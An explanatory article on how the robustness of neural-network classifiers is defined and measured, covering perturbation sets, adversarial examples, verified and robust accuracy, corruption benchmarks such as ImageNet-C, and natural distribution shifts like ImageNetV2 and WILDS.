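# Robustness of AI classifiers to perturbed inputs: stability metrics, attack tests and formal verification

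## What it means for a classifier to be robust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label photographs "car" or "airplane", or messages "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers in robustness research are neural networks, which learn to sort inputs from labelled examples. A classifier is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the clean examples its developers tested it on. The difference may come from an ordinary cause, such as a noisy camera, or from someone deliberately altering the input.

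High accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to robustness. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier with excellent test results can change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. They have since measured robustness by testing networks on altered data, attacking them, sampling random changes, or proving that no change within some limit can alter the answer. These methods often give different numbers for the same network, usually because they measure different properties that are all called robustness.

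### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier is a mathematical function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the 3,072 numbers that represent a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. The output is a list of scores, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities, as in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on mathematical proof methods from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Many researchers instead use the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities in its last step, which gives the same label.

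The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x) = f_c(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than c

Here c is the class the network predicts for the unaltered input. An alteration may shrink the margin a great deal without changing the predicted label, because the label flips only when the margin falls below zero (a tie counts as no flip here).

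A claim of robustness must also specify its perturbation set, which is the set of all altered versions of an input that the claim covers. The set can include almost any kind of alteration. One example from ISO/IEC is every rotation of a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees. Most research, though, defines the set as every input within a distance ε of the original, and calls ε the perturbation size. Three distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one input value, ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. If someone adds 0.3 to one input value and subtracts 0.4 from another, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 and the ℓ0 distance is 2.

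The case for ℓ∞ goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier therefore has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that, however many values change at once. Common practice allows much larger changes than this argument supports. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Values of ε for different distances are not directly comparable. Shifting all 3,072 values of such a photograph by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞ and about 1.74 in ℓ2.

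With these pieces in place, local robustness is the property that no input in the perturbation set around one given input changes the label. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write it in this form:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the chosen distance between the altered input x′ and the original x, and "argmax" means the class with the highest score. The property is hard to establish because it must hold for every input in the perturbation set, which usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test, and a single input with a different label disproves it.

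### A network small enough to check by hand

A very small network makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two class scores:

A = ReLU(x1 + x2)

B = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are A = 1.5 and B = 0.5, so A's score is higher by a margin of 1.

As long as both sums are positive, ReLU has no effect, and x1 cancels out of the margin: (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. If x2 grows larger than x1, score B drops to zero and score A is still higher. For every perturbation considered here, the label therefore flips exactly when x2 falls below zero. Since x2 starts at 0.5, it must decrease by more than 0.5 to flip the label.

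The robustness radius of an input is the largest ε at which the input is still locally robust. For this network at (1, 0.5), the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. The ℓ2 radius is also 0.5, because the shortest path to the boundary changes only x2. Under ℓ0, where one value may change by any amount, the input is not robust, because a large enough change to x2 flips the label, although no change to x1 alone does.

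Now let ε be 0.6. The second input, x2, can then lie anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1, a range of width 1.2, and the label flips on the part below zero, which has width 0.1. If a tester adds uniform random noise of this size, the label flips in 0.1/1.2 of the draws, or 8.3%. An attacker who knows the network subtracts 0.6 from x2. The scores become A = 0.9 and B = 1.1, so the label flips every time. The network is therefore not robust at 0.6, even though the label stays the same under 91.7% of random changes.

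### The ISO/IEC definitions

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the ISO/IEC technical report that opens the series containing the 2023 standard, has the broadest definition in official use. It counts a system as robust if the system keeps performing as well as before "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under all circumstances, and the series breaks the goal into narrower properties.

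Stability is the property that matters most for classifiers. The 2023 standard defines it as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part on statistical methods, defines it more tightly as the ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations. (ISO/IEC closed the vote on that draft in April 2026.) Adding "specified" improves the definition because a stability claim has no definite meaning without a perturbation set. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, and testers usually check it against a threshold. In the example network, the label is stable up to 0.5, but even within that range the margin changes by 2 for every unit of change in x2.

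The two remaining properties, relevance and reachability, play a smaller part in work on classifiers. Relevance concerns which inputs most influence the output, for instance whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Reachability concerns whether a system that a network controls in an environment can ever enter a given set of states, such as a collision between aircraft.

ISO/IEC describes two forms of stability question. In the closed form, a tester asks whether the label is constant within a given ε, and the answer is yes or no. In the open form, the tester asks for the largest such ε, and the answer is a number. For the example network, the closed answer is yes at 0.5 and no at 0.6, and the open answer is 0.5. Solving the open question also solves the closed one for every ε, which is one reason exact radii take a lot of computation.

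Either form makes sense only where the right answer should stay the same. If a perturbation set is so large that it contains genuine pictures of other classes, a classifier that is stable over it must misclassify some of them. Choosing ε therefore requires a judgement about the task. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale because nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty. This limit is about eight times the customary one for CIFAR-10 photographs.

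The standard also has three conditions for a fair comparison between networks. The networks must perform the same task, the tester must apply the stability criterion over the same domain (the set of possible inputs), and the criterion must prove the same objective. Comparing a robustness percentage at 2/255 with one at 8/255 fails the second condition, as does comparing percentages from two different sets of test images.

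### What a robustness claim leaves open

Inputs can change naturally or because of an attack. Two hospital scans of the same patient differ because the patient turns slightly and the lighting in the room varies. The draft third part also separates unusual inputs that still belong to the system's intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a recording from a bad microphone is in-domain, while the speech of an Austrian German speaker is out-of-domain. ISO/IEC counts deliberately altered inputs as in-domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A network that copes well with attacks may still cope poorly with distribution shift.

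The 8.3% in the example is an average over random perturbations, while local robustness concerns the worst perturbation in the set. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors, so the average may be the figure that matters for a device that faces no other perturbations. The average can be badly misleading when someone gains from a wrong answer. The worst case also matters without an attacker if a single failure would have very serious consequences.

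Local robustness describes a classifier's behavior around one input. A proof that no small change flips the label of one photograph does not guarantee the same for another. Safety engineers would prefer a global property, which holds over all possible inputs. But when inputs vary continuously, a classifier that uses more than one label cannot keep its label constant within ε of every input, because some inputs lie right beside a decision boundary. The example network has a radius of 0.5 at (1, 0.5) but only 0.01 at (1, 0.01). Global requirements are easier to write where each input has a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers can state which values are valid. For images, researchers mostly test the local property on a sample of inputs and report the share that pass.

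A stable classifier is not necessarily correct. One that labels everything "cat" is perfectly stable at every ε, but useless. The formula from Le and Cao compares the network's label after a change with its own label before it, not with the correct one. Salvatore and colleagues use the correct class for this comparison, so an input that the network gets wrong from the start cannot count as a success. Labels can also change without affecting overall performance. If fog makes a network misclassify five images it had got right and correctly classify five it had got wrong, its performance stays the same even though ten labels have changed. ISO/IEC acknowledges both possibilities, but still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the outcome more predictable.

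### Bounds from above and below

Researchers report percentages for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Researchers would also like to know the true worst case, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can check every change one by one, so they report two other figures instead.

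Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack, meaning a computer search for a harmful perturbation. It is an upper bound on the true worst case. Every failure that an attack finds is a real one, but the attack may miss others, and Salvatore and colleagues point out that a stronger attack, not yet invented, might succeed where today's fail. (They use the name "robust accuracy" for the ideal quantity and treat the attack result as an estimate of it. In much of the literature the name goes to the estimate.)

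Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, has proved local robustness. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never proves a false property, verified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs for which the network is both correct and locally robust. The true share may be higher because a sound verifier can fail to prove robustness for some inputs where it holds.

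Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 30 of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of 65% against that attack. A verifier proves that 50 of the remaining 65 are robust. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 50% and 65%, because the status of the other 15 images is unknown. A stronger attack or a better verifier would narrow this gap without any change to the network. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if the attack and the verifier use the same images and the same perturbation set.

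The verdict for those 15 images is "inconclusive". The other two possible verdicts in the ISO/IEC standard are proof and counterexample. Verifying the example network can lead to all three. The algebra above proves the property at ε = 0.5, and the point (1, −0.1) is a counterexample at ε = 0.6. A verifier that estimates the scores too loosely can return "inconclusive" at ε = 0.4, even though the property holds there.

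*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the question of where vulnerable inputs lie among the data from the question of whether a particular attack can reach them with the information it has about the model. In this theory, margins, distances, robust accuracies and certificates each describe only one aspect of a model's vulnerability, and a low success rate for one attack may be due more to the limits of the attack than to the robustness of the network.

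None of these figures can be inferred from clean accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. All ten reached at least 99.4% accuracy on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have thought them interchangeable. They then tried to prove local robustness for 100 test images per network. At ε = 0.007, they succeeded for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The verifier had five minutes for each image, so some of that spread may reflect how hard each network was to verify rather than how robust it was. Ten networks is also a small sample.

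### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the worst case a research subject in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a changed image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. They called such inputs adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of less than two steps on the 0–255 scale.

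Random noise did much less harm. The classifier still got 51% of digits right under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them barely readable. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, including a smaller network of the same type that misclassified 20.3% of them. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in that network. This made the effect hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run.

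Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first influential explanation a year later. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas many people had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Consider a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and an attacker may change each value by ε. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε × m × n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if the weights are of similar size, they typically move the score by only about ε × m × √n. With 3,072 inputs, the chosen changes move the score about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size. A fast attack based on this reasoning, with ε = 0.25, raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier on MNIST to 99.9%, and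 that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not seem to be a full explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the direction of that same attack than along random directions. The explanation requires the original image and its adversarial version to lie in the same linear region, and they did not. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which would be odd if the network were close to linear around the input.

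Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples arise from patterns in ordinary datasets that predict the class very well but are brittle and mean nothing to a person. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using these patterns, which an attacker can then alter. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts the experiment behind this idea, in which networks were trained on images altered towards a wrong class and labelled with that class. These networks still did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must carry real information. According to the 2026 paper, the theory does not fully explain all adversarial examples, because some do not directly use such patterns and look more like blind spots in one particular set of weights.

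High-dimensional geometry is another possible explanation. When data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, even a small region of errors lies close to many points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a warning, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible, because real images may occupy a much more structured part of the space. Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, but did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is responsible.

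More recent work looks inside the network at superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Superposition is common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Natural inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many of them together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18 they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody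 yet knows how to control superposition in a full-sized network. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with the one from brittle patterns and finds that the features a network drops when it becomes robust have more interference on average.

There is still no consensus on why small perturbations fool classifiers. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this before proposing their own theory, as do Salvatore and colleagues, who measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class extend in roughly 10 by the same measure. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions,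 though the most robust network still had about 250. This correlation fits the theory but does not show which causes the other.

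## Accuracy on corrupted and naturally shifted data

The simplest way to measure robustness is to score a classifier with the same metric on normal and altered inputs, then take the difference. If a network classifies 90% of clear photographs correctly but only 78% of foggy ones, its accuracy drops by 12 percentage points in fog. The draft third part of the ISO/IEC standard requires testers to set the largest acceptable drop before they begin, because a threshold chosen afterwards could be fitted to the result. The system counts as robust to that kind of change if its drop is smaller than the threshold.

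Measuring accuracy on corrupted or naturally shifted data requires only the network's answers and the correct labels. It also works for changes that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a move to a different hospital or a newer camera. However, the result covers only the alterations in the test data.

The example network's accuracy depends on how the inputs are altered. Suppose the test set has ten inputs, all with x1 = 1 and with x2 running from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the correct class is A for all of them. Clean accuracy is 100%. A faulty sensor that subtracts 0.25 from x2 pushes the first two inputs below zero, so accuracy falls to 80%. A sensor that adds 0.25 causes no errors. The average drop over the two faults is 10 points, but the worst change of that size lowers accuracy by 20 points. The input (1, 0.5) keeps its label in both tests.

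### Matched pairs and separate samples

The two sets of inputs can be matched pairs or separate samples. In a matched pair, the normal and altered inputs differ only in the property under test, such as a photograph with and without artificial fog. Each image then serves as its own control, and the tester can see which answers changed. Pairs are better whenever the tester can produce or find an altered version of the same input.

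With naturally shifted data, testers often can't compare results on the same input with and without the shift. A tissue slide from another hospital, for example, comes from another patient, so the tester has to compare two separate samples. ISO/IEC allows these to differ in size and source, but the property under test must be the main difference between them. That condition is hard to meet because one sample may be harder to classify for other reasons.

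A network may score lower on shifted data because the data is unfamiliar or because it is inherently harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, separates these effects for software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Koh and colleagues trained one network on European fields, and it scored 49.6% on North American fields. Comparing that with its score on European fields could overstate the effect of the shift. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, for example, the heads there are harder to find even for a network that has seen such fields before. They therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included North American images. It scored 63.3% on North American fields, so unfamiliarity with the fields lowered the first network's score by about 14 points.

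The same check can also show that a distribution shift did not cause a gap in performance. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict which pedestrians stopped by New York police carried a weapon. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. The differences remained when they trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results, so they concluded that the data for those groups were noisier.

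### ImageNet-C and its scores

The best-known test with matched pairs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption to its 50,000 validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
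- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, giving 75 altered versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions but allow any other training data. They supply four extra types for tuning, such as spatter from rain or mud.

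Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network, on the same images. For a corruption c, the corruption error (CE) of a network is:

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities)

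The mean of this number over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can score well simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. The relative corruption error isolates the decline by subtracting each network's clean error first:

relative CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates − 5 × its clean error) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates − 5 × its clean error)

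The two scores can rank networks differently. Here is an invented example with one corruption, where the fog column is an average over the five severities:

| | Clean error | Error in fog | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Network P | 30% | 58% | 72.5 | 70 |
| Network Q | 15% | 50% | 62.5 | 87.5 |

Q makes fewer mistakes than P in fog, so it is the better choice for driving in it. But Q loses 35 points in fog and P loses only 28, so P has the better relative score. A buyer should usually look at the absolute score. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new method adds anything beyond higher accuracy. It should never be reported alone, because a network that labels every image "cat" loses no accuracy in fog and gets a perfect relative score of 0.

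The same reversal occurs with real networks. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has a mean corruption error of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative score of 105.0 is slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had made networks more accurate but had barely changed their robustness to corruption. One exception is DenseNet-121, which makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has better absolute (73.4) and relative (92.8) scores.

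Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change which network ranks higher, because it gives mistakes more weight on corruptions that AlexNet handles better. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness, so a brightness mistake raises the score more. Suppose one network has an error of 30% under changed brightness and 80% under impulse noise, while another has 40% and 68%. The second has the lower plain average, 54% against 55%, but after division by AlexNet's errors the first has the lower average, 70% against 72%.

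The relative score depends even more on the baseline, because AlexNet loses only 13 points of accuracy under changed brightness but nearly 49 under impulse noise. One extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 to a network's relative score for brightness and 2.0 to its score for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative error of 229 on JPEG compression, partly because AlexNet loses little accuracy on compressed images.

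Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline can be used, even a hypothetical classifier that is always wrong, which makes the score a plain average error rate. Some later researchers also use a plain average. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) drops the AlexNet baseline and reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, the original 15 and the four extra ones. Mean accuracy is easier to interpret, but it cannot be compared with a mean corruption error from another paper.

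Mean corruption error can hide large differences between corruptions, whichever baseline is used. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports almost the same mean for an ordinary network and a specially trained one, 82.4 and 83.5. But the special training reduced the error on digital effects from 62% to 56% and increased it on noisy images from 76% to 85%, which is important to anyone working with a noisy sensor. The remedy is to publish the error for every corruption and to set a separate threshold for each one that matters, as ISO/IEC does for each part of a system's domain.

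The average also depends on which corruptions it includes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for including three noises and four blurs but no occlusion (such as a tree hiding half of an object), translation or rotation. Noise and blur make up nearly half of the score. ISO/IEC asks testers to try meaningful combinations of perturbations, but ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from light JPEG compression of every image.

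### Flips along a sequence of images

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability directly, with a second dataset called ImageNet-P. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very slightly from one to the next. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time, and in others it rotates, tilts or gets brighter. There are ten such perturbations. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames between which the label changes:

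flip probability = (number of label changes between neighbouring frames) / (number of neighbouring pairs)

The frames in the noise sequences have no natural order, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame instead of with its neighbour. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When the picture changes slightly in scale, ResNet-18's answer changes between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet's changes 23.5% of the time, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

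A model that is more stable on these sequences can be less accurate on corrupted images. VGG-19, an older design, has a higher error score than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7), but its predictions flip less often (a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8).

Like other measures of stability, the flip rate ignores whether the labels are correct. It can also miss a lasting change when it compares only neighbouring frames. If the label in a 31-frame sequence changes right after the first frame and never changes back, comparing neighbours gives a flip probability of 1 in 30 (3.3%), while comparing every frame with the first gives 100%. Comparing neighbours is useful for measuring flicker in video output, and comparing with the first frame is useful for checking whether the original prediction persists.

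### New photographs of the same classes

Real photographs vary in many ways at once, unlike synthetic tests, where the researcher knows exactly what changed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers struggle even when the variation is almost too subtle to describe. They tried to repeat the original ImageNet procedure to build a new test set. They took images from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then showed paid workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick the ones that contained a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The final set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per class, which workers picked about as often as they picked the original ones.

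Every network was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point of the drop.

One suspect was the old test set itself. Researchers had spent years tuning their networks against it, so the old scores might have been inflated. In that case the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The results went the other way. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and across all of them the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

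new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test, networks gained slightly more than one point on the new test. This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, although overfitting that lowered every network's accuracy by the same amount would be harder to detect.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. To test this, they made two more sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had picked more often. The workers' average selection rate was 73% for the main set, 85% for the second and 93% for the third. Average accuracy differed from that on the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. Accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across the three sets, although all had correct labels and a reader would struggle to tell them apart. This means a performance drop between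 separate samples depends partly on how the samples were chosen. It also depends partly on the networks, because people do about equally well on the original test and on ImageNetV2.

### Effective robustness

The straight line suggests a better question than how much accuracy a network loses. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ask whether it loses less than other networks with the same clean accuracy. They call the answer effective robustness:

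effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from a line through the results of many ordinary networks. ResNet-152, for example, scores 78.3% on the original ImageNet test and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, so the effective robustness is 0.3 points. The raw drop of 11.3 points looks alarming, but it is what one would expect from any network of that accuracy. A network with the same clean accuracy and 70% on the new images would have an effective robustness of 3.3 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, so their own values differ slightly.)

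Effective robustness resembles the relative corruption error, which is also meant to remove the influence of clean accuracy. The relative error compares a network's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's, while effective robustness compares it with the typical drop at that level of clean accuracy, estimated from dozens of networks.

Effective robustness can also mislead on its own, because a training method might raise it by lowering clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data with the method minus accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both measures. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary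 training.

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. 86 of the networks used a protective method, and 30 were trained on much more data than usual. Most protective methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Among the networks with nonstandard training, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so a good ImageNet-C score in 2020 was weak evidence of robustness on new photographs.

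That finding concerns averages over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of robustness to natural shifts, although training on them did little to improve it. Training on one combination of artificial image changes did help with a natural shift, giving an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. So synthetic methods sometimes transfer to natural data, but not reliably.

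More varied training data helped most, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. Another trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23, so more data alone was not enough. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of it, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

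### When clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. In many cases, nearly all models fell on one line. The fit is usually expressed as R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

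| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | the same regions, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. For shifts like the first four, the most reliable way to improve accuracy on shifted data was to improve accuracy on familiar data.

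Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve of width σ around their own centre, and a linear classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If each centre is a distance m from the boundary, the accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the width by γ, the accuracy becomes Φ(αm/(γσ)). The probit function is the inverse of Φ, so on the probit scale the shift multiplies every classifier's accuracy by the same number, α/γ, and all the classifiers fall on one line.

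If α/γ is 0.7, for instance, an accuracy of 97.7% (2 on the probit scale) falls to 91.9% (1.4), and an accuracy of 84.1% (1) falls to 75.8% (0.7).

The shift may also push the centres in a random direction. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly affects accuracy. An attacker who knows the classifier, however, can choose a direction that greatly reduces it. A network can also rise above the line if its earlier training data contained information about the shift. The line can break if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same statistical structure as the CIFAR-10 photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

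Sometimes accuracy on familiar data does not predict accuracy on shifted data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Effective robustness means little there because it depends on that prediction. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with noisy training data and many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. A tester therefore needs some results from the new setting before relying on clean accuracy as a guide.

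### Shifts between hospitals, regions and users

The tissue slides belong to WILDS, whose datasets come from practical applications. Koh and colleagues report, among others, these results for standard training:

| Task | Measure | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in slides from a new hospital | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Land use in later satellite images | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
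| Toxic online comments | accuracy for the worst subgroup | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Star ratings by new reviewers | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Code completion in new projects | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

For comments and star ratings, the "familiar" figure is the average over everyone, so the gap shows how much worse the system works for some people than on average. The toxic comment classifier was 92% accurate overall but little better than chance on one subgroup, which the overall figure alone would not have shown. Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, the gap between regions appeared only when the images came from later years than the training data.

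Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed for shifted data. On most of the datasets, none clearly beat standard training. The exception was toxic comment classification, where giving more weight to the worst subgroup raised accuracy on that subgroup from 56% to 70%.

Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops in performance, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often real-world shifts reduce performance. They rejected several datasets where the shift made little difference, including one on object recognition by cars in different places.

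### Training data that resemble the test

Corruption benchmarks are meant to test how a network handles changes it has not seen before, but they may not do so if the network trained on similar ones. Many methods that improve ImageNet-C scores use augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Researchers leave out the exact corruptions in the test, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is too weak. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did much better on motion blur without having trained on motion blur itself.

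To test whether networks do better on corruptions that resemble their training data, one study trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes. It used the internal features of a separate network to measure how similar each test corruption was to the closest training alteration. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, greater similarity correlated with lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). A few similar examples were enough to keep error low. In training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

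Popular augmentation methods did significantly worse on a new set of corruptions designed to look different from those in ImageNet-C, though some still beat ordinary training. Part of the progress on ImageNet-C was therefore real, and part came from augmentations that happened to resemble the test corruptions. A fair comparison needs corruptions that resemble neither the augmentations nor each other, and a clear statement of what was used in training.

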